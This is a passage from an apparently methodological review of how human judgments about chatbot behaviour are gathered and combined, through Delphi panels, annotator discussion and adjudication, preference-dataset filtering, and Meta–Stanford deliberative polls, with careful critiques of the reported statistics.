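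Other test designers have held meetings instead. Ten people guided the design of *K-Bench* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle mental-health conversations. They included clinicians, former patients and two AI developers, and met about every two weeks. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, which describes another safety test, notes that no universal guidelines yet exist on what a chatbot should do when a user may be at risk.

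Few Delphi studies have dealt with AI, and most of those are about health. No AI company appears to have published a Delphi panel on how its own chatbot should behave, or said that it adopted the results of someone else's.

### Adding an AI model to the panel

In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) added Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to a panel of human experts. The model summarised published evidence and answered the same questions as the experts. They tried this in two studies of exercise training. Six senior experts answered 143 questions on endurance running, and another six answered 159 on strength and mixed training. Each study had only one round, so it lacked the repeated questioning that usually defines a Delphi.

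Their main contribution is a way of classifying agreement by people's reasons as well as their ratings:

| Tier | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Strong | At least 75 per cent agree, for clearly shared reasons |
| Conditional | Ratings vary, but shared reasons specify when the statement holds |
| Operational | 67–74 per cent lean the same way, and the rest have only minor reservations |
| Divergent | No coherent agreement on ratings or reasons |

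The conditional tier might have suited Ben and Ines on the fictional antidepressant panel, who rated the schedule 2 and 8. If both would accept the schedule with regular checks for relapse, they have a conditional agreement that their ratings don't show.

The percentages are less informative with six people, because a single vote separates strong agreement (five out of six, or 83 per cent) from operational agreement (four out of six, or 67 per cent). One facilitator also coded everyone's reasons and ruled on every case in which opposing views might be reconciled, so the share of questions on which a panel "agrees" depends partly on how that person reads the comments.

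Gemini reproduced 95 per cent of the conclusions in six published expert consensus documents on subjects such as concussion and back pain. It also leaned the same way as a new panel of six clinicians on 95 per cent of 20 questions about insomnia. The first result is weaker evidence that Gemini can predict experts' conclusions, because its training data may have included the documents. The researchers told it to use only evidence from before each document, but an instruction can't remove what a model learned in training. The second result avoids most of this problem, although the questions came from one of the six documents. Both results concern subjects with a large medical literature, and Gemini differed from the experts on four strength-training questions that called for judgement about context.

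### Replacing the panel with models

Other researchers have used language models instead of human panellists. In *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025), simulated experts answer for a fixed number of rounds without human supervision. Khan and Prithula (2025), in *(Ψ) PSI-DELPHI*, used Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek v3 as the panel. Each model scored six things that education rules might protect, such as students, data and schools, from 5 to 10 according to how much protection they deserve. The models then received one another's anonymised scores and reasons, and scored again.

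Khan and Prithula report an intraclass correlation of 0.92 in the first round and 0.96 in the second, which suggests that the models agreed almost completely before they saw each other's answers. The first figure is probably too high, because the researchers seem to have entered one model's scores against the wrong items. The reason given for that model's data score is about schools, and the reason given for its schools score is about teaching and assessment. According to its second-round explanation, its schools score fell from 7, but the table gives the first-round score as 5. Matching the scores to the reasons lowers the first-round correlation to about 0.75, so the models seem to have started further apart and converged much more than the paper reports.

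The models' explanations don't make it clear why they changed their scores. The same model raised its score for the reliability of knowledge with the words "I accept the consensus view", and then added an argument. Another kept a score partly because it was in line with the group's mean. If a human panellist wrote this, readers would suspect conformity.

Whatever the cause, agreement among models is weak evidence that people would agree. Models learn from much of the same text and from similar preference data, so they are likely to share mistakes. Suppose the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ. If all the raters are equally reliable, the average of *n* of them is only as precise as the average of this many independent raters:

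n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.9, three raters are equivalent to 1.07 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.11. The 0.9 is an assumption, and Khan and Prithula had no human panel to estimate the real value from. Several copies of one model with different job descriptions would probably have a higher ρ than three models from different companies.

A panel of models could hide human disagreement even if the models made no mistakes. In the video-game example, training on a six-to-four split could produce a model that refuses about 98 per cent of the time. Ten copies of that model, answering separately, would all refuse in about 84 per cent of trials, even though the people they learned from were divided. Further rounds would not recover the view of the four people who disagreed.

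Khan and Prithula acknowledge that models lack lived experience and that their judgements carry less legitimacy in regulation. They recommend simulated panels for early exploration, with human experts checking the results. For a question about chatbot behaviour, models could draft the options and likely objections, and people could do the rating.

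## What happens when annotators revise their labels after seeing other people's?

Annotators who see a colleague's label often change their own, but some of them would have changed it anyway if asked a second time. Before researchers attribute changes to discussion, they need to know how often annotators change their answers when they relabel the same items alone.

### Changing an answer alone

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) estimates how consistently people judge chatbot replies. Participants compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one reply in each pair drew on personal details about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same reply in 51 of them (68 per cent). They repeated their preference in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called a reply "much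 better" (74 per cent), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (59 per cent).

A switch to "about the same" counted as a change, so not all of the other 24 answers were reversals. With only ten people, the gap between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance. The researchers took the gap seriously enough to test their reward model only on strong preferences.

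How consistently annotators repeat their own labels varies with the task. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), annotators tagged errors in AI-written descriptions of video clips and later retagged some of the descriptions. For the Italian descriptions, their self-agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.66 for English-sounding phrasing to 0.19 for a missing name. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), by contrast, annotators who rated how similar two replies were gave stable answers after a long delay, even with the order reversed. But they agreed only weakly with each other about similarity of meaning, and asking them again would not have removed that disagreement.

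Random changes can also look like persuasion. Suppose every annotator in a large pool picks reply A 80 per cent of the time and reply B 20 per cent of the time. Anyone who picked B the first time has an 80 per cent chance of picking A the second time. A researcher who counted only the dissenters would find that four in five had joined the majority, even if none of them had seen anyone else's labels. The researcher also has to count the people who left the majority.

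In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their second scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, which was higher than either annotator's correlation with their own first scores. This pattern is harder to attribute to chance. The annotators may have worked more carefully the second time, settled on a shared reading of the task, or influenced each other, but the correlation alone isn't enough to tell which.

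### Where the figure of 18.6 per cent comes from

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many of the answers in preference data are not preferences at all. They report that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of harm labels. They also give examples from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. One annotator rated the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot greeted them back, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers examined 44 such repeats, but chose them because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so they can't be used to estimate how common this instability is.

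The 18.6 per cent comes from a different dataset, PluriHarms, in which people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so the researchers measured consistency across similar requests. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Less consistent annotators also tended to give lower harm ratings. Dropping the least consistent annotators therefore raised the average rating. It also changed the majority's classification of 18.6 per cent of the requests.

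That doesn't mean 18.6 per cent of the labels were wrong. Someone who rates nearly everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may favour strict annotators over lenient ones. Similar requests can also deserve different scores. The researchers compared seven pairs of requests in detail and judged one request more harmful than the other in four pairs.

According to the paper's abstract, filtering also shifts average ratings by over 13 points. But in the results section, 13.2 points is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. The 13.2-point gap shows how much a verdict can depend on whose answers are counted, even before annotators discuss anything.

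### Labelling alone, then discussing

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied discussion among 316 online workers. Some judged whether product reviews were sarcastic. Others judged whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a certain place, a task with official rules. The work took four sessions of about 15 minutes, starting an hour apart:

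1. Workers labelled ten texts alone, stated their confidence and highlighted the words that supported each answer.
2. Software put them into groups of three, with one dissenter for each disputed text. They explained their labels in a group chat under pseudonyms.
3. They replied to one another, and then each privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable".
4. They saw everyone's final answers and explained why they had or had not changed their own.

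The third option let workers stop arguing without pretending to agree. Workers with few disputed texts also got extra ones to label, so nobody could save time by guessing what the majority would say. The pay was less well designed, because a lone dissenter could cost the others money. Workers could earn an extra 50 cents for a disputed text if everyone in the group gave the correct answer.

Groups were less likely to agree when members attributed the dispute to subjectivity, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. But members chose these explanations after the discussion, and some may have called a text subjective because they had just failed to agree on it. Groups were also less likely to agree when members wrote similar amounts than when one person wrote far more than another. In the uneven groups, one person may have had the better argument, or the others may have given up.

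One worker explained a resolved case by saying, "After rereading, I realize the whole review is a joke". Rereading alone might have been enough to resolve it, so the researchers had 24 other workers reconsider their answers by themselves and 26 reconsider after seeing who disagreed with them, without any discussion. They conclude that discussion can make answers more accurate, though these comparison groups were small.

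Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, proposed deciding first which items are worth discussing. Their annotation tool measures ambiguity and disagreement separately. Items on which people disagree go to discussion, and the participants' conclusions become new guidelines. Ambiguous items, like the reclaimed slur, go to someone who can find more context, which would spare annotators a pointless argument.

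Many research teams discuss every disagreement and report only that they resolved it. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) also reports why its annotators disagreed. Two annotators judged whether a fact-checking note written for one social media post also applied to another. They disagreed on 48 of 186 pairs and resolved all 48 by discussion. Only 13 of the disagreements (27 per cent) came from reading or attention errors. Another 14 were about whether the post made a factual claim at all, and the rest involved other differences in interpretation or background knowledge. In the finished dataset, labels changed to fix a reading error look the same as labels changed to settle a difference of interpretation.

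Some projects require annotators to reach a set level of agreement before they can finish. In *PsyGUARD* (2024), a project on detecting suicide risk in counselling messages, if the three annotators of a batch had a kappa below 0.6, organisers returned the whole batch to them, repeatedly if necessary, until their kappa was above 0.6. Because of this requirement, the final kappa is weak evidence of whether three new annotators would agree.

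### When agreement rises and answers get worse

Researchers can only check whether discussion improves answers if they know the right ones, so Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026) used chess puzzles in *DELICHESS*. Players chose one of five moves on their own, discussed the puzzle in groups of two to five, and then chose again on their own. A chess program ranked the moves, and players scored 1 for the best move, 1/2 for the second best and so on. The average score rose from 0.47 to 0.55 after discussion. Everyone took part in a discussion, so some of the gain may have come from looking at the board twice.

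Results varied a lot around the average. Over 321 puzzle discussions, the group's score rose in 157, fell in 114 and stayed the same in 50. In 52 discussions, the group came to favour the best move after only a minority had chosen it at first. In 60, at least one player had the best move at the start, but the group ended up favouring another. Agreement was a poor guide to whether a group had improved. Among the discussions in which a larger share of players ended on the same move, 143 groups improved and 102 got worse.

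There are some signs that players responded to reasons. They were more likely to adopt the most talkative player's move if it was the best one and if that player gave more reasons, but the amount of talking made no clear difference. A team labelling chatbot replies has no equivalent of a chess program for checking whether discussion led its members to better answers.

### Exchanging written reasons

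Annotators can also read a written argument for the opposing answer and reconsider without replying. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019) compared this with live discussion in pairs, using 23 difficult questions about whether a sentence showed that someone had lived in a place. Under the official rules, for instance, a national official lives in the country she serves, but a city official does not necessarily live in the city.

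Reading one counter-argument raised workers' average accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, and live discussion raised it by 16.7. In a discussion, workers could address a partner's specific mistake and meet several partners in turn, so a persuasive minority answer could spread.

Discussion cost much more than reconsidering alone. Each worker earned 50 cents for a discussion, which took 225 seconds on average, and 5 cents for a reconsideration, which took 14 seconds. Much of the difference came from paying people to wait for a partner to type. Even after accounting for cost, Chen and colleagues found that discussion made the combined answers about 5 points more accurate. They had trained workers beforehand to recognise a good argument and cite the rules by name, an advantage that annotators who disagree about a chatbot's behaviour often lack.

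*When Models Disagree* (2026) describes an exchange closer to those disputes. One human annotator and four language models wrote short labels for the main point of public comments on a proposed rule, then saw one another's labels and revised their own. The annotator changed 21 labels (52.5 per cent). Twelve of the revised labels matched an idea a model had already proposed, and nine expressed new ideas. In one case, the annotator explained that a quotation picked out by a model showed the first label was too narrow. In another, the annotator kept a label that none of the models shared and gave a reason. These notes are better evidence of learning than the number of changes. But the study had only one human annotator, who did not make a second attempt without seeing the models' labels, and people reword free-text labels easily.

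### Letting a senior judge decide

Adjudication gives disputed items to someone with more authority or experience. *Universal Dependencies for Learner English* (2016), which labelled the grammar of sentences by learners of English, used a strict version. A second annotator had to approve or replace every label the first had given, which prevented approval by default. The pre-filled answers in the 272-expert survey of AI risks made such approval easy. A third annotator then judged each dispute without knowing who had given which answer, and could reject both.

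Adjudication usually takes little work because the adjudicator sees only a few items. For part of *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test for AI tutors, three workers labelled each item and the majority label was used. A senior researcher decided only when all three disagreed, which happened in 152 of 3,600 cases (4.2 per cent). In *CUA-SWE* (2026), two reviewers labelled recordings of AI agents doing software work. Adjudication covered 110 differences and changed only 17 of the main reviewer's labels. The main reviewer may usually have been right, or the process may have favoured the existing label.

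Annotators can also learn a judge's answers in advance. For *DeliChess*, annotators labelled what each message in the chess discussions did, whether it expressed uncertainty, and whether it would be useful coming from an AI moderator. The researchers trained 14 candidates on 34 messages and hired the 12 who agreed best with the reference labels. On average, these 12 matched the reference 65.4 per cent of the time at first and 92.3 per cent after seeing it and revising their labels.

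Zhu and colleagues warn against reading the second figure as a measure of reliability. It reflects how candidates responded to seeing the reference labels, whereas the first measures how well they agreed with those labels independently. Someone who copied every reference label without understanding it would score 100 per cent on the second. The researchers later ran a better test by having 12 of the 107 discussions labelled again independently. The table compares the three kappas.

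| What annotators judged | Before seeing the reference | After seeing it | Independent relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the message does | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Whether it is tentative | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Whether it would be useful from an AI moderator | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.61 |

The comparison is rough because the last column measures agreement with another annotator's labels on different messages. Still, agreement about tentativeness did not fall when annotators worked independently, probably because the guidelines tied tentativeness to words such as "maybe". Usefulness depends more on opinion, and about half of the rise in agreement about it disappeared.

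### Can models simulate the experts' discussion?

Experts' time is expensive, so He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested whether language models could reach the same conclusions as experts. Two education researchers had been labelling what tutors did in maths lessons. Each week they labelled new material separately, discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus, and updated the codebook that defined the labels. They initially disagreed on 336 of the 825 tutor messages in an early set.

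For each of the 336 cases, two copies of the model GPT-4o started from the experts' original labels and debated for up to ten rounds. They reached the experts' eventual decision 52.1 per cent of the time. When each copy also had a description of its expert drawn from that person's doctoral thesis, the figure was 47.6 per cent. Both figures count debates that ended without agreement as failures. Excluding those debates raises the 52.1 per cent to about 59 per cent.

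That is not impressive, because if the experts always settled on one of their two original labels, tossing a coin would match them half the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models might do better. But even a more capable model could reach different labels, because the experts were also deciding what their labels should mean, and another decision could be equally sensible.

He and colleagues then tried a method that took less of the experts' time. Each expert worked alone for just under three hours, labelling 60 messages on which several models disagreed and writing down the reasons. A model used these labels and reasons to rewrite the early codebook. With the new version, models matched the experts' consensus labels 64.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.8 per cent with the codebook the experts had developed over six months. Each expert estimated spending about 300 hours on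 that larger project. The three-hour method had an advantage in this comparison because the experts had already worked out most of their differences by then.

### Leaving disputed items out

The makers of large preference datasets rarely have annotators discuss their labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 annotators, published by the chip company Nvidia. Three to five people independently rated each pair of replies from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Each wrote a sentence or two to justify their rating, but the other annotators did not get to read it and reconsider their own.

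The researchers kept the three scores closest to one another. If those differed by more than 2 points, they dropped the pair from the dataset, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. Otherwise they averaged the three scores and rounded the result. Pairs with a final score of 0 stayed in the published data, but the researchers did not use them to train reward models.

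The rule can hide serious disagreement, and it can also exclude pairs on which annotators barely disagree. Suppose five annotators give −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three scores, −2, −2 and −1, average to −2 after rounding, so the pair goes into training as a clear win for the first reply, although two of the five preferred the second and one of them strongly. If three annotators give −1, −1 and 1, the average rounds to 0 and the pair is left out of training.

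Filtering also raises the reported agreement. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, which they attribute partly to the filtering. This measure penalises large differences more than small ones. The previous version of the dataset, HelpSteer2, scored 0.88 in the same comparison. Yet when Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual judgements for HelpSteer2 and one other dataset, they found frequent disagreement in both. Developers can instead train on the spread of labels, which preserves the disagreement.

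### What each method costs and what its labels mean

| Method | Reported cost | What the final label records |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a counter-argument | 14 seconds and $0.05 per item (Chen and colleagues) | One person's answer after seeing an objection |
| Live discussion in pairs | 225 seconds and $0.50 per person per item (Chen and colleagues) | One person's answer after a two-way argument |
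| Discussion in threes | About an hour and $6 per person, for up to ten items (Schaekermann and colleagues) | Separate final answers, which may include "irresolvable" |
| Expert consensus | About 300 hours per expert, including writing the codebook (He and colleagues) | A decision that two experts reached together |
| Senior judge | One extra judgement for each disputed item | The judge's reading |
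| Filtering | Three to five labels per item, some of them discarded (Wang and colleagues) | The view of the three annotators who agreed most |

Whether the cheapest method is the right one depends on which of Coyne's three roles annotators have. If they stand in for a chatbot's designers, a designer can settle the disputed items. If they supply evidence about a community, a judge who overrules them changes the result. If they have authority to decide, the separate final answers in the third row suit them best, because the group can finish without anyone having to concede.

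Whichever method they choose, developers can also have some annotators answer again alone after the same delay, then subtract the changes in those annotators' answers from the changes that followed discussion.

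## What did deliberative polls on chatbots and AI agents find?

A deliberative poll includes a control group, which most annotation projects lack. Its members answer the same survey twice without discussing anything. Since 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several of these polls on AI, most of them with Meta. The clearest finding comes from the first, in which people in four countries turned against chatbots that use past conversations without telling the user. Many of the other changes in opinion look weaker after subtracting the control group's changes.

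### The six steps

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, first described the deliberative poll in 1988. Ordinary polls often reach people who have barely thought about the question, and Fishkin wanted to know what they would say once they had. The procedure has six steps:

1. A polling firm surveys a representative sample of the public.
2. The organisers invite some of these people to an event and keep others as a control group.
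3. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which an advisory committee has checked for balance.
4. They discuss the proposals in small groups. A moderator makes sure that each group covers the main arguments and that everyone has a chance to speak.
5. Each group chooses questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answer them in front of all the participants.
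6. Participants answer the original survey again in private, and so does the control group.

Unlike most Delphi panellists, participants in a deliberative poll talk to one another, but they are not shown how the others voted or asked to agree. If the antidepressant schedule had gone to a deliberative poll, Ada could have argued with the pharmacist directly and asked a psychiatrist a question, but she would not have learned that the median was 6. The organisers would have reported how many people were for and against the schedule at the end, without applying a consensus threshold.

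The participants are also members of the public rather than experts. Fishkin treats their second answers as an estimate of what the whole public would think if everyone had the same chance to consider the question. Nobody can check that estimate by asking the public, because the public hasn't had that chance. Confidence in it has to depend on the quality of the sample and the briefing, and on the comparison with the control group.

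### A weekend in four countries

Meta ran the largest of the AI polls on 28 and 29 October 2023 with the Stanford lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) published the results in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. The 1,545 participants came from Brazil (336), Germany (402), Spain (414) and the United States (393), and each national group deliberated separately in its own language. Another 1,108 people formed the control groups. The agenda had 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave.

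Software moderated the video discussions in place of humans. It managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had not spoken, intervened when someone was uncivil, and moved each group through the proposals. Most participants seem to accept this arrangement, but in a 2025 forum on the same platform, 20 per cent thought the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

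To find participants, the polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,300 members of its online panels, which people join voluntarily. About 5,500 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and kept another 1,502 as controls. Turnout among those invited was 38.9 per cent, ranging from 31.7 per cent in Brazil to 44.0 per cent in Spain. Of the controls, 73.8 per cent completed the second survey.

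Drawing the controls from other volunteers was a good decision, because volunteers may differ from everyone else. But the two groups were still selected differently, since participants had to give up a weekend and controls only had to fill in another questionnaire. Of the people they invited, the organisers sent the second survey only to those who attended, so nobody can compare everyone invited with everyone who wasn't.

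The recruitment doesn't support Chang and colleagues' conclusion that the results apply to the general population. Only 9.4 per cent of the people first interviewed took part. YouGov weighted the answers to match each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this can't correct for an interest in AI. About six in ten participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot less than a year after ChatGPT's release, probably well above the share among the public.

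### What participants supported

Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The table gives the percentage in favour of four of these proposals before and after the event.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | 41.6 → 30.2 | 33.7 → 24.7 | 44.9 → 37.9 | 43.7 → 34.0 |
| Use past conversations if users know and can see and delete them | 77.4 → 83.4 | 78.2 → 81.4 | 74.6 → 87.8 | 67.3 → 78.0 |
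| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible if users know | 52.7 → 63.4 | 53.3 → 57.9 | 45.9 → 61.5 | 47.1 → 51.7 |
| Keep an entertaining chatbot to its persona | 41.6 → 47.9 | 40.8 → 48.5 | 41.3 → 56.2 | 42.7 → 58.3 |

Participants accepted many chatbot behaviours as long as users knew about them, but they did not want constant reminders. The share of Americans who wanted a chatbot to say that it was a bot in every reply fell from 33.6 per cent before the event to 19 per cent afterwards. In Spain, it fell from 21.6 to 6 per cent. After the event, more people preferred occasional reminders or a single notice when users sign up.

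The forum didn't necessarily make people's views more consistent. After the event, 77.8 per cent of German participants thought developers should train chatbots to offer only friendly companionship, not romance. But 37.2 per cent thought informed users should be free to use chatbots in any way they like, "including romantic relationships". These figures total 115 per cent, so at least 15 per cent of German participants supported both. Before the event, the overlap could have been as small as 3 per cent. A developer might reconcile the two positions with a default that adults can switch off, but participants didn't vote on that option.

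Not all participants absorbed the briefing. The share of American participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or make things up, rose from 34.0 to 49.6 per cent. Only 37.3 per cent could identify the correct description of how chatbots work, although the briefing included it.

### Subtracting the control group

The last proposal in the table would stop a chatbot with an entertaining personality from answering questions that don't fit that personality, so a pirate chatbot would refuse to help with a tax return. American participants rated this 5.92 on average before the event and 6.51 afterwards, a rise of 0.58 before rounding. Considered on its own, the rise is statistically significant, which by the usual standard means that a change at least this large would occur less than one time in 20 if only chance were involved.

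But the American controls also went up, from 5.93 to 6.23, without a briefing or a discussion. A difference in differences subtracts their change from that of the participants:

0.58 − 0.30 = 0.28

About half of the apparent effect also occurred among people who stayed at home, and the remaining 0.28 is not significant. The people at home may have thought more about the question after the first survey, seen something in the news, or answered a little differently the second time, as annotators do when they relabel the same items alone.

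The forum may have had an effect even if a result isn't significant. The controls' answers also vary by chance, so subtracting them makes the estimate less precise. The method assumes that participants would have changed as much as the controls did without the forum. That is plausible for two groups of volunteers, but less certain when one group is the four in ten who turned up.

The finding on using past conversations without telling the user holds up much better. American participants lowered their rating of this proposal by 0.97 and controls lowered theirs by 0.37, a published difference of −0.595. In Brazil, participants lowered their rating by 1.06 while controls raised theirs by 0.09, a difference of −1.148, the largest in any country. The difference was −0.491 in Spain and −0.46 in Germany. Of these two, only the Spanish difference is statistically significant, but they are so close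 in size that the results don't show that Spaniards changed their minds and Germans did not.

Subtracting the change in the control group makes the most difference to the American results as a whole. Chang and colleagues report a difference in differences for 36 proposals. American participants' views changed significantly on 16 of these, but only four of those changes remain significant after the subtraction.

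### How many results would chance produce?

Brazil had seven significant differences in differences, Germany eight, Spain eleven and the United States four. With 36 proposals and a 5% significance level, chance alone would produce an average of 1.8 per country, or 7.2 in total. The observed total was 30, so the forum almost certainly changed some opinions.

However, the number of significant results is hard to attribute to chance in Brazil but not in the United States. If the proposals were independent and the forum had no effect, a country would still get four or more significant results about 10 per cent of the time, but seven or more only about 0.2 per cent of the time. These percentages are rough because the proposals overlap. Someone who cares about privacy will answer all three questions about past conversations similarly, so false results tend to come in clusters.

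A common remedy is to divide the one-in-20 standard by the number of tests, which here would require a probability below about 0.0014 for each proposal. Chang and colleagues mark four results as below 0.001, and these pass easily:

- Brazilians turned against using past conversations without telling the user.
- Spaniards became more favourable to using past conversations if the user knows.
- Spaniards also became more favourable to using them if the user knows and can delete them.
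- Germans became more favourable to chatbots that rely mainly on sources from the user's national organisations.

### When the two groups started apart

The German result on that list is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Participants raised their rating from 5.32 to 5.80, while controls, who did not deliberate, lowered theirs from 6.02 to 5.49. The difference in differences is 1.009, the largest in Germany, but slightly more than half of it comes from the drop among controls.

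Before the forum, participants and controls in Germany gave significantly different ratings to 13 of the 36 proposals, compared with three in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States. The gaps were often as large as the forum's estimated effects. On free use of chatbots, including for romance, German participants began 1.06 points below the controls, and the estimated effect was 0.60. Chang and colleagues nevertheless regard the gaps as small, since both groups were on the same side of each question or near the middle.

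Five of Germany's eight significant results concern proposals on which participants and controls started apart. On four of these, the participants moved towards the controls' starting position. On the fifth, about using a chatbot's help in a relationship without telling the other person, the controls moved towards the participants' starting position. Some movement of this kind happens without deliberation, because unusually low or high first ratings tend not to repeat (regression to the mean). This effect can't explain all of the movement, because the gap grew on four of the other eight proposals with a starting gap.

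On three of the four proposals with significant American results, participants also moved towards the controls' starting position. The exception is the first row of the table:

| Proposal | Participants | Controls | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | 5.11 → 4.15 | 5.14 → 4.77 | −0.595 |
| Use past conversations if users know and can see and delete them | 6.98 → 7.50 | 7.49 → 7.50 | 0.513 |
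| Cite only peer-reviewed science or major press outlets | 6.41 → 6.76 | 6.96 → 6.76 | 0.548 |
| How often to tell users that they are talking to a bot | 2.18 → 2.33 | 2.56 → 2.52 | 0.204 |

The last row appears to use a scale from 1 (with every reply) to 4 (never). In the second and third rows, participants' final results were exactly the same as the controls', so the second survey alone shows no difference between Americans who spent a weekend on these questions and those who didn't. The first row is the only one where the two groups started with similar results and finished with different ones.

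Before the event, participants in Brazil were 0.67 points less favourable than the controls to using past conversations without notice. They then moved further from the controls, whereas regression to the mean would have brought them closer. In all four countries, the gap between participants and controls on this proposal was wider after the event than before.

### Support from people who had no opinion before

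A rise in support can also come from people who had answered "do not know". In Germany, agreement that chatbots used for information should give predictable rather than edgy answers rose 11.8 points, from 63.2 to 75.0 per cent. The share answering "do not know" fell by 11.4 points, and the share who disagreed fell by only 0.7 points. The totals don't show how each person moved, but the simplest explanation is that undecided people came to agree and hardly any opponents changed their minds.

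The American figures on entertaining chatbots are similar. Support rose by 15.6 points while "do not know" answers fell by 10.6, so people who had been undecided could account for about two-thirds of the gain. Opposition fell by 2.7 points.

A forum is held largely to help people form opinions on things they have never considered, so this isn't a fault, and the briefing may have given them good grounds for their opinions. Chang and colleagues noticed something similar in the knowledge questions, where correct answers tended to replace "don't know" rather than wrong answers. But a company that reads "support rose by 12 points" may think the arguments changed objectors' minds, when it may still have as many objectors to deal with as before.

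The finding on past conversations doesn't depend on undecided people. In Brazil, the share answering "do not know" barely changed, from 5.6 to 4.9 per cent, while support fell by 11.4 points and opposition rose by 14.3. At least some Brazilians who had supported the practice must have stopped supporting it.

### The 2024 and 2025 forums

Meta and Stanford held a second poll on generative AI in October 2024, this time about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It took place in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with 887 participants by Meta's count and about 1,000 controls. According to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, participants considered 19 proposals. They preferred users to actively choose what an agent remembers, rather than have it remember by default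 or ask only once. They also wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing something, and to tell users when they are responding to emotional cues. According to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, participants also preferred agents adapted to their culture or region over standardised ones.

The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives also rose, from 77.2 to 88.7 per cent in Nigeria and from 76.0 to 87.8 per cent in Turkey, but only from 62.7 to 63.8 per cent in South Africa. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab published these figures in 2026. They cover participants only and are not adjusted for changes in the control group.

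The same series shows how quickly such results can go out of date. In the United States, 49.8 per cent of participants saw AI's impact as positive before the 2023 forum and 54.4 per cent did afterwards. A new American sample in November 2025 began at 38.2 per cent and ended at 47.2 per cent. Deliberation raised the figure both times, but the 2025 participants finished below where the 2023 participants had started. The samples and the wording differed slightly, but a company that relied on the 2023 figure in 2026 would probably be too optimistic about public opinion.

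In November 2025, Stanford also ran the Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, the first poll that several companies shared. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists the companies as Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and that they wanted agents to ask about their cultural preferences rather than infer them from location or language.

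Both accounts describe the findings in words, without percentages or comparisons with a control group, so they leave out most of what a developer would need from the full results. The public's preference for low-risk tasks over high-risk ones is unsurprising. It would be more useful to know where people draw the line, for instance how much money an agent may spend before it has to ask permission. Stanford announced another industry-wide forum for later in 2026, with more companies, but its results do not appear to be public yet.

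The most detailed recent figures come from a separate Meta forum that month on AI glasses. Meta lists 550 participants in India and the United States, and the Stanford lab's June 2026 analysis covers the 319 Americans. Support for glasses that record only when the wearer tells them to rose from 72.5 to 85.5 per cent. Opposition to glasses that constantly process their surroundings and automatically choose what to record rose from 54.7 to 72.7 per cent. Up to about half of the increase in opposition could have come from people who had answered "do not know", whose share fell by 9.4 points.

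The controls in this forum also took both surveys, but the analysis compares them with the participants only at the start and gives no difference-in-differences estimate, which would compare how much each group changed. In 2023, 12 of the 16 significant changes among American participants were no longer significant after that comparison, so readers should treat this forum's before-and-after figures with caution.

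### Who paid and who chose the questions?

*Big Tech Driven Deliberative Projects*, by Malkin and Alnemr, lists Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as four AI companies that have commissioned deliberative projects. For the 2023 forum, Meta chose the four countries, all of which have many Meta users, and designed it with Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team. Chang and colleagues don't say who wrote the proposals or who paid, though it was presumably Meta.

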